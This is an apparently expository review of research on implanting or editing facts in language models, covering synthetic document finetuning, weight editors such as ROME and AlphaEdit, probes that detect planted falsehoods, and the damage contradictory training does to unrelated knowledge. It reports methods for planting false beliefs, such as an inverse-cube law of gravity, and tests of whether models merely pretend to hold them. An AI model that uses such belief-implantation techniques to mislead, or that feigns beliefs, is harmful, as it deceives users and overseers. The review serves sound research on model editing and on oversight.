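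Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model notice that something is wrong, using six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked for more rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced exact token budgets. In every case they also told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of these methods consistently lowered the belief rate. Within a single response, the model switched between accepting and rejecting the claim at most 10 percent of the time.

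One of the model's responses about cakes compared the two temperatures, describing 350°F as common advice before concluding that 450°F was better. Nothing else in the study came closer to an unresolved conflict, but the response still gave the user a single temperature.

This result is limited because the experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, beyond which the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, in which case different training could change the result. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

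### What probes find inside the model

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with two kinds of linear probe.

The researchers trained the standard truth probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a certain airline is a company. The probes used the layer 35 activations at the last token of the model's answer. The researchers then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, once with the new answer filled in and once with the original. They counted a claim as successfully implanted only when the probe classified the new answer as true and the original as false.

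SDF passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. The probe has only two outputs, so it had to assign even a disputed statement to one of them. It could not have revealed a conflict between the new answer and the original, even though the results appear to show that the model accepted one and rejected the other. Prompting also passed for most claims, although prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure. The probe therefore seems to detect which answer the model treats as true in the current context. Consistent with this, instructing models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the probe's reading much more for prompted models than for SDF models.

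The adversarial probes were a stricter test. They checked whether any single direction in the model's activations could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The implanted true facts were an important control, because without them a probe could succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

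These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the after-cutoff claims and on three of the five before-cutoff claims, which were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. When the researchers removed the true implanted facts from the training set, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims, so SDF leaves some trace of its own.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can distinguish from genuine knowledge. They broke down one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, to see what it was using. Some features related to falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical questions or to words for what is normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often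 than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been partly detecting a style of writing.

The results still suggest that the probes may detect conflict between a claim and what the model has learned. They failed on every claim for which the model had stored no competing fact, and did best where the competing fact was strongest. But the claims also differ in plausibility, and the researchers trained the probes to separate true claims from false ones rather than to detect contradictions. A better comparison would use two equally surprising claims, only one of which contradicts something the model has learned.

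### The model with two laws of gravity

After SDF on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text.

This model has the first of the four capacities, since it gives different answers to different prompts. It is less clear that it has the second, because neither task requires it to recognize that the two laws conflict. To solve a physics problem, it needs a formula, and it uses the one it learned most recently. A request to find an error implies that there is one, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate.

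Other results also suggest that the framing of the question affects the answer. In some cases, models found more falsehoods in a text when told that another model had written it than when told that they had written it themselves. When the researchers presented the true and false universe contexts together and asked which was more likely, SDF models did not reliably choose the false one for egregious claims. So a model can often identify the true account when a prompt presents both. This is evidence that the model can compare the accounts, but it doesn't show whether the model had registered any conflict beforehand.

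Another possible explanation is that SDF models are only pretending. Slocum and colleagues compared them with an unedited model told to pretend a claim was true. The unedited model did well on simple questions but much worse when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it also dropped subtle and before-cutoff claims far more often than SDF models did. This is a good argument against pretence for plausible claims, but Slocum and colleagues do not report the same gap for egregious ones, such as a false law of gravity.

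The simplest explanation of the gravity model's behavior is therefore that it has learned two answers, each for a different context. The evidence that it holds a contradiction would be stronger if its work on an ordinary physics problem mentioned both laws or showed uncertainty about which to use.

### Side effects

SDF can make a model bring up what it has learned where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for ALS. Without the tags and web pages in the training mixture, such a model might mention Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Including them greatly reduced these intrusions but did not eliminate them.

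Models trained without the precautions could also sometimes name the implanted topic when told that they had recently learned something false. They named it about as often when told that they had recently learned something true, so they probably named it because it was prominent rather than because they had detected the falsehood.

The model's preoccupation with its training topic is visible in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and finetuned models on the same unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. For a model trained on false claims about cakes, decoding this difference gave words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations as it wrote made it produce text resembling its training documents.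 Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the theme those documents share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect, though in some cases the model then learned the claim less well.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found the opposite problem at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often didn't use it in the tasks where it was supposed to matter. Dropping the tags and, in some experiments, the web pages improved the results, so measures that keep a fact out of answers where it doesn't belong can also keep a model from using it where it does. Some models also became worse at ending their answers. Between 2 and 10 percent of responses from gpt-oss-120b ended in random tokens or text resembling a web page, while Kimi K2.5 had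 almost no such failures. Scores on benchmarks of general knowledge and instruction-following also fell.

For a method meant to correct facts, the most worrying side effect is that the model becomes worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called "orrenite", and measured the probability that each model gave to "real".

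| Model | Real things | Famous fiction | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| After SDF | 0.963 | 0.063 | 0.343 |

The figure for real things comes from the set matched with the invented ones. The models still treated real things as real and Hogwarts as fictional, but they became more likely to treat names they had never seen as real, probably because their training documents confidently described things that do not exist. A variant that trains one model to accept whatever claim appears in a special part of its prompt did less damage, with a figure of 0.116 for invented things. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed in either case, so a routine check of abilities would have missed the problem.

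*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a related change in the activations. After such training, true and false statements were harder to separate with a linear probe. If SDF blurs the distinction in general, a probe classifying an implanted claim as true is weaker evidence that the model represents the claim as knowledge. This is less of a concern for the results of Slocum and colleagues, who checked that their standard probes still worked on other sets of true and false statements.

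## What a contradictory edit does to the old fact and to unrelated knowledge

Success on the edited prompt does not show what happened to the original answer. Suppose an editor changes Cavalli's university from Ukopnwm to Ohfgrgr, and the model then completes the biography with Ohfgrgr. The edit may have removed the support for Ukopnwm, as the overwriting view implies, or left it in place and added stronger support for Ohfgrgr, as critics of weight editing suspect. It may also have changed the model's answers about unrelated people.

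### Offering the model both answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether edited models still choose the new answer when the prompt offers both the old and new answers. They edited 1,000 facts from ZsRE in Llama 3 8B and repeated the main tests on Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the edits correct mistakes. For example, the unedited model names Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changes the answer to John Russell Hind. After editing, the model is asked the question again with both answers as options, plus "uncertain" in some versions, and must reply with a letter. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer unaided but does not choose it in this test.

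The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after edits with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to learn how to edit, while UltraEdit needs no such training.

| Editor | Written, with the answer's earlier tokens supplied | Written unaided | Chosen over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
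| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5 percent of the time but chose it only 41.9 percent of the time, not far above the unedited model's rate. (Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model, but their percentages are slightly above it.) The low rate of choosing the new answer was not apparent from the token probabilities. On the edited questions, RLEdit raised the new answer's log-probability above the original answer's by 8.17 on average, which in natural logarithms makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable.

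A multiple-choice question requires a different computation from an open one, since the model has to compare two names and produce a letter. RLEdit's changes apparently had little effect on that computation, and the original answer kept most of its advantage there. This is good evidence that the edit hid the original answer. AlphaEdit shows no such gap overall, so editing weights doesn't always produce surface compliance. But its score doesn't prove that the new answer replaced the original, because the model would also choose a new answer that merely outweighed the original.

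Gu and colleagues then added short passages to the prompt. With passages supporting the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time, down from 79.4 percent and below the unedited model's 14.0 percent. They conclude that editing weakens the old answer without firmly establishing the new one. However, passages supporting the new answer raised the rate to between 88 and 94 percent in every model, edited or not, so much of the effect is ordinary reliance on the prompt. The passages for the original answer were also especially persuasive, because the unedited model had written them and the researchers kept only those that led it to repeat its answer.

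When the passages supported a third name, edited models chose "uncertain" more often. They may have been responding to a conflict, but the third name was not among the options, so a model that simply accepted the passage would also have had reason to choose "uncertain".

### Prompts that bring the original answer back

An edited model can also return to its original answer when the prompt offers no choice of answers. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as President of the United States. It completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but goes back to Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The researchers call this superficial editing, and tested it by opening prompts with a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary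 of the original answer, or the original answer repeated.

In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on every plain prompt, but the original answer returned in 72.5 percent of cases after a Wikipedia summary, 68.2 percent after repetition and 34.5 percent after a question. For ROME, the figures were 55.0, 61.7 and 38.4 percent. They built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the original answer, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

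To find where the reversal happens, they ran the edited model on a prompt with and without the added opening, and copied residual streams from one run to the other. At the last token of the subject's name, the opening weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the original. The reversal came later, at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads added information favouring the original answer. Switching off these heads in ROME-edited Llama lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent but raised the new answer's only from 16.5 to 20.7 percent, so the heads contribute to the reversal but don't fully explain it.

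Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the original knowledge. But all of their openings put the original answer in the prompt, and attention heads can copy names from earlier text. A model might output "Biden" because the name is in the prompt, even if the edit had erased the stored fact. A useful control would be to put an unrelated politician's name in the opening instead. If the model output that name as often as it output "Biden", copying would explain the result, and only a higher rate for "Biden" would indicate that the stored fact had survived.

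### Recovering the original answer from the weights

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that never mentions the original answer. The method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

*W*′ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a term, and *u* and *v* are vectors that give its directions. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix that strongly favours the new object, so the edit may dominate one or more of the largest terms. In GPT-2 XL, the first term points in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 8B, the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit seems to be spread over several terms.

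Deleting the largest terms often undid the edit. For example, after an edit had moved the headquarters of the Greek army to Glasgow, the deletion made GPT-2 XL answer "Athens" again. The experiments covered 310 single edits per model and tried deleting up to 15 terms. At the best setting for each model, the edited model again gave the unedited model's next word in 94.5 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80 percent for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The procedure only deletes terms and uses neither the original weights nor any information about the edited fact, so whatever made the model say "Athens" must still have been in the edited weights.

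The percentages overstate how many facts survived, though, because they count any match with the unedited model's next word. For "Last Comic Standing was released on", the edit had installed "MTV", and the deletion restored "DVD in the US on". The edit is gone, but the original continuation did not answer the intended question.

The same work also recovered the new answer from the edited matrix alone by training other weights in the model to decode it. For ROME edits, this method was 91 to 99 percent accurate on familiar types of relation. The paper attributes this success mainly to overfitting, since editing makes the new object far more probable than necessary.

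Undoing selected edits is harder in a large batch. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and then tried to undo 50 of them without disturbing the rest. Their method learns to shrink individual entries of the vectors *u* and *v* instead of deleting whole terms. On ROME edits to Llama 3 8B from CounterFact, 76 percent of the selected facts then matched the unedited model's next word, and 84 percent of the others kept their edited output. With AlphaEdit, the figures were only 50 and 57 percent. Deleting all the large terms restored the original output for about the same share of AlphaEdit's selected facts, 51 percent.

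AlphaEdit may remove more of the original answer than ROME does, or it may only mix the edits more thoroughly with other information. Either could explain why an attempt to recover the answer fails, but a successful recovery shows that the information was still there. At least for single ROME edits, the original answer often survives in the weights.

### Edits that contradict other edits

An edit can contradict an earlier edit as well as a fact from training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, found that editing methods have particular trouble when the contradiction involves a reversed relation or a rule that combines several facts. Consider this pair:

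1. The capital of Poland is changed from Warsaw to Kraków.
2. The country of which Kraków is the capital is set to Austria.

Suppose one edit makes Kraków the capital of Poland and a second makes it the capital of Austria. These edits contradict each other, since a city is normally the capital of at most one country. AGM would require the reasoner to accept the second fact and give up either the first or the rule. ROME gives up neither. It keys the first fact to "Poland" and the second to "Kraków", and if these keys are nearly orthogonal, neither update affects the other. The model then answers "Kraków" when asked for Poland's capital, and "Austria" when asked which country Kraków is the capital of. Both edits count as successful, even though together they introduce a contradiction.

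Edits to the same question do interfere with each other. Gu and colleagues edited their 1,000 facts to the correct answers, then to deliberately false ones, then back. In the choice test, the AlphaEdit model picked the correct answer 79.4 percent of the time after the first round and 56.8 percent after the third. The rate fell from 41.9 to 27.8 percent for RLEdit and from 37.3 to 34.2 percent for UltraEdit.

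Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to residues left by the conflicting edits. AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing earlier edits may contribute to its decline, because by the third round it protects the false answers too. A retracted edit still affects the model's answers, unlike in the idealised ROME calculation.

A small test of FABLE, the method for editing whole paragraphs, gave results that are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues built 100 cases by hand, each with two different descriptions of one subject, and taught both to Llama 3 8B. The ROUGE-L score for reproducing whole texts was 93.0, compared with 97.8 in the ordinary test. When answering questions about details, the model recalled 49.6 percent of key phrases, compared with 53.3 percent in the ordinary test. Wang and colleagues suggest that storing individual facts separately from the full text gives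 some protection against conflict.

The scores don't show which description the model favored or whether its answers ever mentioned a disagreement. The set-up is also unclear. One answer cannot closely match two very different texts, so either the two descriptions had different questions, or they shared most of their wording, or the test scored only one of them. If the questions were different, the model could have learned each description separately, without any conflict between them.

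### Damage to unrelated facts

Contradictory training may also harm a model's knowledge of unrelated facts. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) compared training that adds facts with training that contradicts them. They first taught a model 2,000 facts and tracked how well it retained them. In one condition, they then taught it 1,000 compatible facts. In the other, the model had learned another 1,000 facts along with the 2,000, and they then trained it on contradictions of those additional facts. The 2,000 tracked facts were unrelated to the contradictions, so an ideal learner would have kept them all.

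Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. After ordinary finetuning on the compatible facts, it still gave the right answer for about 93 percent of the tracked facts, compared with 18 percent after finetuning on the contradictory ones.

Clemente and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by training only some neurons. They recorded how strongly earlier training had pushed on each neuron, and called the least affected ones "plastic" and the most affected ones "stubborn". They called a neuron a "candidate" if the new facts pushed on it strongly. For compatible facts, training only plastic neurons kept accuracy on the tracked facts above 98 percent, although the model needed more of these neurons to learn the new facts. For contradictory facts, no choice of neurons prevented the damage. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, in percent.

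| Method | 10 contradictions: learned | 10 contradictions: unrelated facts kept | 1,000 contradictions: learned | 1,000 contradictions: unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 100 | 10.7 | 99.1 | 18.2 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 98.8 | 59.6 | 99.6 | 19.9 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 2.0 | 90.9 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 20,000 random neurons | 94.4 | 68.8 | 99.5 | 23.5 |
| ROME | 24.0 | 89.1 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
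| MEMIT | 0.0 | 96.2 | 19.8 | 60.5 |

Clemente and colleagues conclude that even 10 to 100 contradictory facts reduce a model's retention of unrelated facts to below 60 percent. With 100 contradictory facts, this was true for every choice of neurons that let the model learn most of them. With 10, several choices let the model learn nearly all of the contradictory facts while keeping between 62 and 69 percent of the unrelated ones. Most of the methods that kept more learned few of the new facts.

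GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, showed the same contrast between compatible and contradictory facts. In GPT-2 XL, training a restricted set of neurons damaged the tracked facts even when the model failed to learn the contradictions. These models are small by current standards, and the facts were simple statements that the experimenters had taught them shortly before. A larger model might keep those 2,000 facts while losing others that nobody was tracking, so a test at scale would have to check a much broader range of facts.

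Other experiments show that contradictory edits don't always cause such severe damage. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a single ROME edit had only a small effect on neighbouring facts, and in the ICML comparison, 100 AlphaEdit edits hardly changed a reasoning model's mathematics scores. Neither experiment included compatible facts for comparison, so these results don't contradict the finding that training on contradictory facts does more damage than training on compatible ones.

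### Recognising a contradictory fact before training on it

If contradictory facts are more dangerous, it would help to identify them before training. Clemente and colleagues built classifiers that sort statements into familiar, novel and contradictory. For each statement, they ran the model forwards to get its activations and backwards to get gradients, which indicate how training on the statement would change the model, but they did not update the weights. They then reduced each layer's values to a few statistics, such as the mean and quartiles, and used these as inputs to standard classifiers.

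The best accuracy in the main results was 94.7 percent for the original GPT-2 small and 99.5 percent when the model was first finetuned on the familiar facts. Guessing would give about a third. Internal states were not essential, since a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities scored 98.3 percent on the original model and 97.8 percent on the finetuned one.

These classifiers may partly be detecting low probability, since a contradictory statement ends in a word the model considers unlikely, and four output probabilities alone were enough for 85 percent accuracy. Strange names could also have made the novel statements easy to recognise, because GPT models wrote them about invented people and places, including a Sylvan Myrthil whose mother tongue is Sylvan. Plausible new facts about real but obscure people would make a harder test.

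In these experiments, the model reads a statement that conflicts with a stored fact, whereas in the Cavalli case both conflicting answers are stored. A developer could use the classifier to detect that the second biography contradicts the first before training the model on it, but Clemente and colleagues did not test whether the classifier can find a contradiction after the model has learned both.

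Clemente and colleagues suggest using such a warning to avoid overwriting altogether. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet still remember that it used to count as one, and roughly when and why this changed. A model could similarly learn which biography named which university, but the researchers did not try this.

### Two explanations of the damage

One possible cause is that different facts share representations. Facts about people's mother tongues probably depend on some of the same weights, so training a model to stop saying "French" for one person could make it less likely to say "French" for others. Adding a compatible fact about a new person doesn't require changing an old answer, so it might change those shared weights less.

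The results for plastic neurons, which earlier facts hardly used, count against a simple version of this explanation. If the damage came from overwriting the neurons that earlier facts relied on, avoiding those neurons should have helped. But training only 20,000 plastic neurons on 1,000 contradictions preserved 7.7 percent of the unrelated facts, less than full finetuning did. Shared representations could still be responsible indirectly. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so changing plastic neurons can still disturb earlier facts.

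The other explanation is over-strong optimisation, in which training on contradictory facts changes the weights too much. To see why this might happen, suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1 percent because it has no information about the person. To raise one answer to 50 percent, training must increase its score by ln 999, or about 6.9. Now suppose the model already gives the original answer 99.9 percent and divides the rest equally among the other 999. Raising one of those to 50 percent requires an increase of about 13.8, twice as much, if the other scores stay the same. Training can also lower the original answer's score, but it still has to close the same gap between the two scores.

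Clemente and colleagues report that full finetuning needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts. Full finetuning on only 10 contradictions did at least as much damage as on 1,000, which is hard to explain if each contradiction adds its own damage. When only some neurons were finetuned, however, more contradictions generally did more damage.

In another experiment, which used LoRA with the same training settings for compatible and contradictory facts, the contradictory facts still did far more damage. A longer training schedule therefore can't be the only cause, but larger changes to the weights could still explain the difference. The gradient from a fact shrinks as the model learns it. The LoRA models had difficulty learning the contradictory facts, so the gradients from those facts probably stayed large throughout training.

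Evidence from other editors is mixed. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, the editors that favoured the new answer most strongly also changed the probabilities of unrelated answers most. This pattern did not hold on Qwen2.5 7B, where UltraEdit left the original answers more probable than the new ones on average but changed the probabilities of unrelated answers more than twice as much as RLEdit did.

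Over-strong optimisation probably explains much of the damage in Clemente and colleagues' experiments, but they did not hold the size of the weight changes constant. A better test would compare contradictory facts with equally improbable new facts that contradict nothing the model has learned, and stop training in both cases once the weights had changed by the same amount. Optimisation would be the better explanation if the difference in damage disappeared, and shared representations would be the better explanation if it remained and was greatest for facts with the same relation or the same original answer.

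## Whether edited models draw the consequences of a new fact

Besides changing facts that should stay the same, an edit can fail to update facts that should change with it. If Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr, he belongs on its list of graduates and probably lived near it as a student, and any claim that depended on his time at Ukopnwm needs rechecking. An edit that changes only the model's answer about the university creates new contradictions between the edited fact and related old facts.

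### Editing as belief revision

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Peter Hase, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and others, argues that editing is essentially belief revision, since researchers want an edited model to take in a new fact and remain consistent. Editing therefore inherits problems that philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on solutions. The published version describes thirteen open problems.

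Hase, Hofweber and their co-authors point out that what follows from new evidence depends on what a reasoner already believes. They use the raven paradox as an example. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unexamined object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it is very weak evidence if billions of objects remain. Two reasoners with different beliefs about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. In Cavalli's case, the relevant background belief is that people attend only one university. Hase and his co-authors knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

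A new fact can also be compatible with several states of the world. Suppose a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. The problem is common because denying a true claim usually leaves many alternatives. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer any particular new address. AGM doesn't solve this either, since it lets the reasoner choose which beliefs to give up. Without such a choice, a benchmark can't specify what probability an edited model should give to Obama being American.

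Edits also lack context. An editing program typically receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and a target such as "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. A person would want to know who had made this claim and whether someone had moved the tower. Developers want a model to accept their own corrections, however surprising, and to resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users. An edit request doesn't indicate whether it is a developer's correction or a user's falsehood, so it is unclear whether a model that resists the edit has failed.

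It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs to revise. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate whichever author fits the prompt. An edit would then change the beliefs of one simulated author, whom nobody chose, and the original answer could return when a different prompt called for a different author. But training on human feedback rewards true and consistent answers, which may give a model something more like a view of its own. Nobody knows how far this goes. When an edit doesn't generalise, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or the lack of a single set of beliefs.

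Even a model with one coherent set of beliefs might not have learned how to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of texts, and training on human feedback uses a fixed set of judgements, so neither requires a model to take in a change and work out what follows. There is therefore little reason to expect a few more steps of next-token training to produce rational revision. However, Hase, Hofweber and their co-authors mention that during finetuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have been informative than from noisy ones, so they may have some ability to weigh evidence.

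A model also has two ways to express a degree of belief, or credence. It can express 80 percent confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving the title a probability of 80 percent, or by writing "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure of it" every time. Raising the title's probability to 95 percent may not change what the model writes about its confidence. But if an edit gives the hedged sentence a probability of 100 percent, the title that begins it also gets a probability of 100 percent, and the model looks overconfident to anyone who reads only the probabilities. Similarly, a model can express a conflict by splitting its probability evenly between Cavalli's two universities or by writing that his biographers disagree, and an edit could produce either without the other.

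### A small world with an ideal reasoner

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues avoided disputes about what a model should conclude by building an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and defined dependencies between relations. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. They generated ten sentences for each fact, of which at least six gave the main answer and the rest could give others. They also added sentences labelled true or false and sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", which brought the corpus to 204 million tokens. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

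The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that keeps Dirichlet counts of the corpus's sentences, starting from one for each possible answer. It treats an edit as a batch of further sentences, just large enough to raise the new answer's probability to 95 percent. To find the probability of an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

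As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible schools, and that six of the ten sentences about a person name the first and four name the second. Adding one to each gives counts of 7 and 5. For the second school to reach a probability of 0.95, an edit must count as 128 sentences, since (5 + 128) / (12 + 128) = 0.95. Suppose also that 60 percent of people from the first school are film producers and 5 percent are politicians, while 10 percent of people from the second are film producers and 60 percent are politicians.

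| Probability | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at the second school | 42% | 95% |
| Is a producer | 39% | 12.5% |
| Is a politician | 28% | 57% |

The edit concerns only the school, but it should also change the most likely occupation.

In one test case of this form, the corpus gave Grace Stone Coates's place of education as "scions", and the researchers changed it to San Salvador University. This changed the ideal reasoner's most likely occupation for Coates from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model gave the new university a high probability after the edit but did not change the occupation accordingly. It still did not rate the statement that Coates was educated at San Salvador University as true, even though it would now produce that statement.

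The researchers made the edits with a rank-1 LoRA update to the MLP layers, a method very similar to ROME. The table covers the edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a related, or downstream, question about the same subject. It gives the percentage of the model's answers that agreed with the ideal reasoner's.

| Question | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90 | 100 |
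| Downstream fact, same subject | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, other subject | 91 | 90 |
| Downstream relation, other subject | 98 | 98 |

The fall from 97 to 1 percent means that the model drew almost none of the edits' consequences, not that the edits destroyed its knowledge of occupations. These are the cases in which the downstream answer should change, so a model that kept all its old downstream answers would score zero. The edits were precise, since accuracy on downstream facts fell only from 93 to 76 percent across all of them, including those that should leave the downstream answer alone.

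The standard is also debatable. The ideal reasoner infers Coates's occupation entirely from education, by pooling evidence about everyone who attended each school, even though the corpus also described people's occupations directly. A reasoner who had repeatedly read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after a correction about the university. The 1 percent figure therefore reflects failures to follow the rules of this artificial world, and some of those failures would be sensible in the real world.

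The researchers also tested whether the model's probabilities were logically consistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one, but the model's sums were off by 0.22 on average before editing and 0.23 after. Its errors were 0.34 for statements joined by "and" and 0.21 for statements joined by "or", and editing did not change them. These two tests assume that the joined statements are independent, which need not be true. Since the errors were there before editing, they mainly show that this small model had never learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean. Hase, Hofweber and their co-authors acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

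The probability that the model completes a sentence with a certain answer should match the probability that it rates the finished sentence as true. Editing increased the average difference between the two from 0.40 to 0.52. The edit changed what the model would write much more than what it would rate as true, so the model could contradict itself about the edited fact as well as about its consequences.

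### Questions that take two steps

Two earlier benchmarks had already documented this failure in pretrained models. MQuAKE, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains questions that require a chain of facts, at least one of which an edit has changed. RippleEdits, which Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests what they called ripple effects. Its six criteria, as listed in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), include logical generalisation, two kinds of composition, and the preservation of other facts. Some later work, such as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), instead uses "ripple effects" to mean unwanted changes, so a method that reduces them may be doing the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues wanted.

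*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compared methods on 100 RippleEdits edits, using the same subjects for each method. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding retrieved facts to the prompt scored 44 percent, while AlphaEdit and ROME, which edit the model's weights, scored 17 and 15 percent. The unedited model also scored 15 percent, presumably because some questions ask about facts that should stay the same.

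How far a weight edit spreads depends partly on how similar the keys are, as ROME's algebra implies. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five methods and found that related facts changed correctly more often when their keys were moderately close to the edited one. Very close keys could make results worse if the related facts needed different new answers. Whether one fact logically follows from another doesn't depend on how similar their keys are, as the earlier example of a university's list of graduates illustrates.

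MQuAKE scores can overstate how often models use a new fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes questions whose answer is the edited object from questions that require using that object to find another fact. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. A question might identify her through facts about someone else and ask for her citizenship, and a model can answer "Japan" by repeating what it was trained to write. To answer "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", it must use Japan to find another fact. In the test set for Qwen2.5 7B, 241 of 300 two-step questions ended in the edited object, and finetuned models answered 81 to 89 percent of these correctly. They answered only about 30 percent of the questions that required a further fact, even though they could recall 97 to 100 percent of the new facts.

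This seems to happen because finetuning mostly changes what the model writes, not what it looks up next. To answer the question about the head of state, a model has to represent the country at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" and use that representation to retrieve the second fact. Shi compared this representation with those the original model forms when it reads the names of the old and new countries. At layer 24 of 28, where the model finishes using it to retrieve the second fact, the representation was closer to the new country's in 23 percent of questions before editing and only 38 percent after finetuning.

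Shi then used activation patching to replace the representation with the original model's representation of the new answer. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the old answer or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. This is good causal evidence that the model could perform the second step but was often using the wrong country. The old and new answers can therefore both affect a single response at different stages of the computation without the model comparing them.

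Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the finetuning loss. One pulls the phrase's representation towards the original model's representation of the new answer's name, and the other keeps the representations for a few other subjects where they were. The edited models answered 62 to 71 percent of the harder questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the original models on the corresponding chains of original facts. AlphaEdit, which the analysis also covered, reached 46 to 53 percent and preserved far more of the answers about other subjects. Its first step worked only when the question named the edited subject directly, and accuracy fell to between 2 and 12 percent when the model had to work out the subject.

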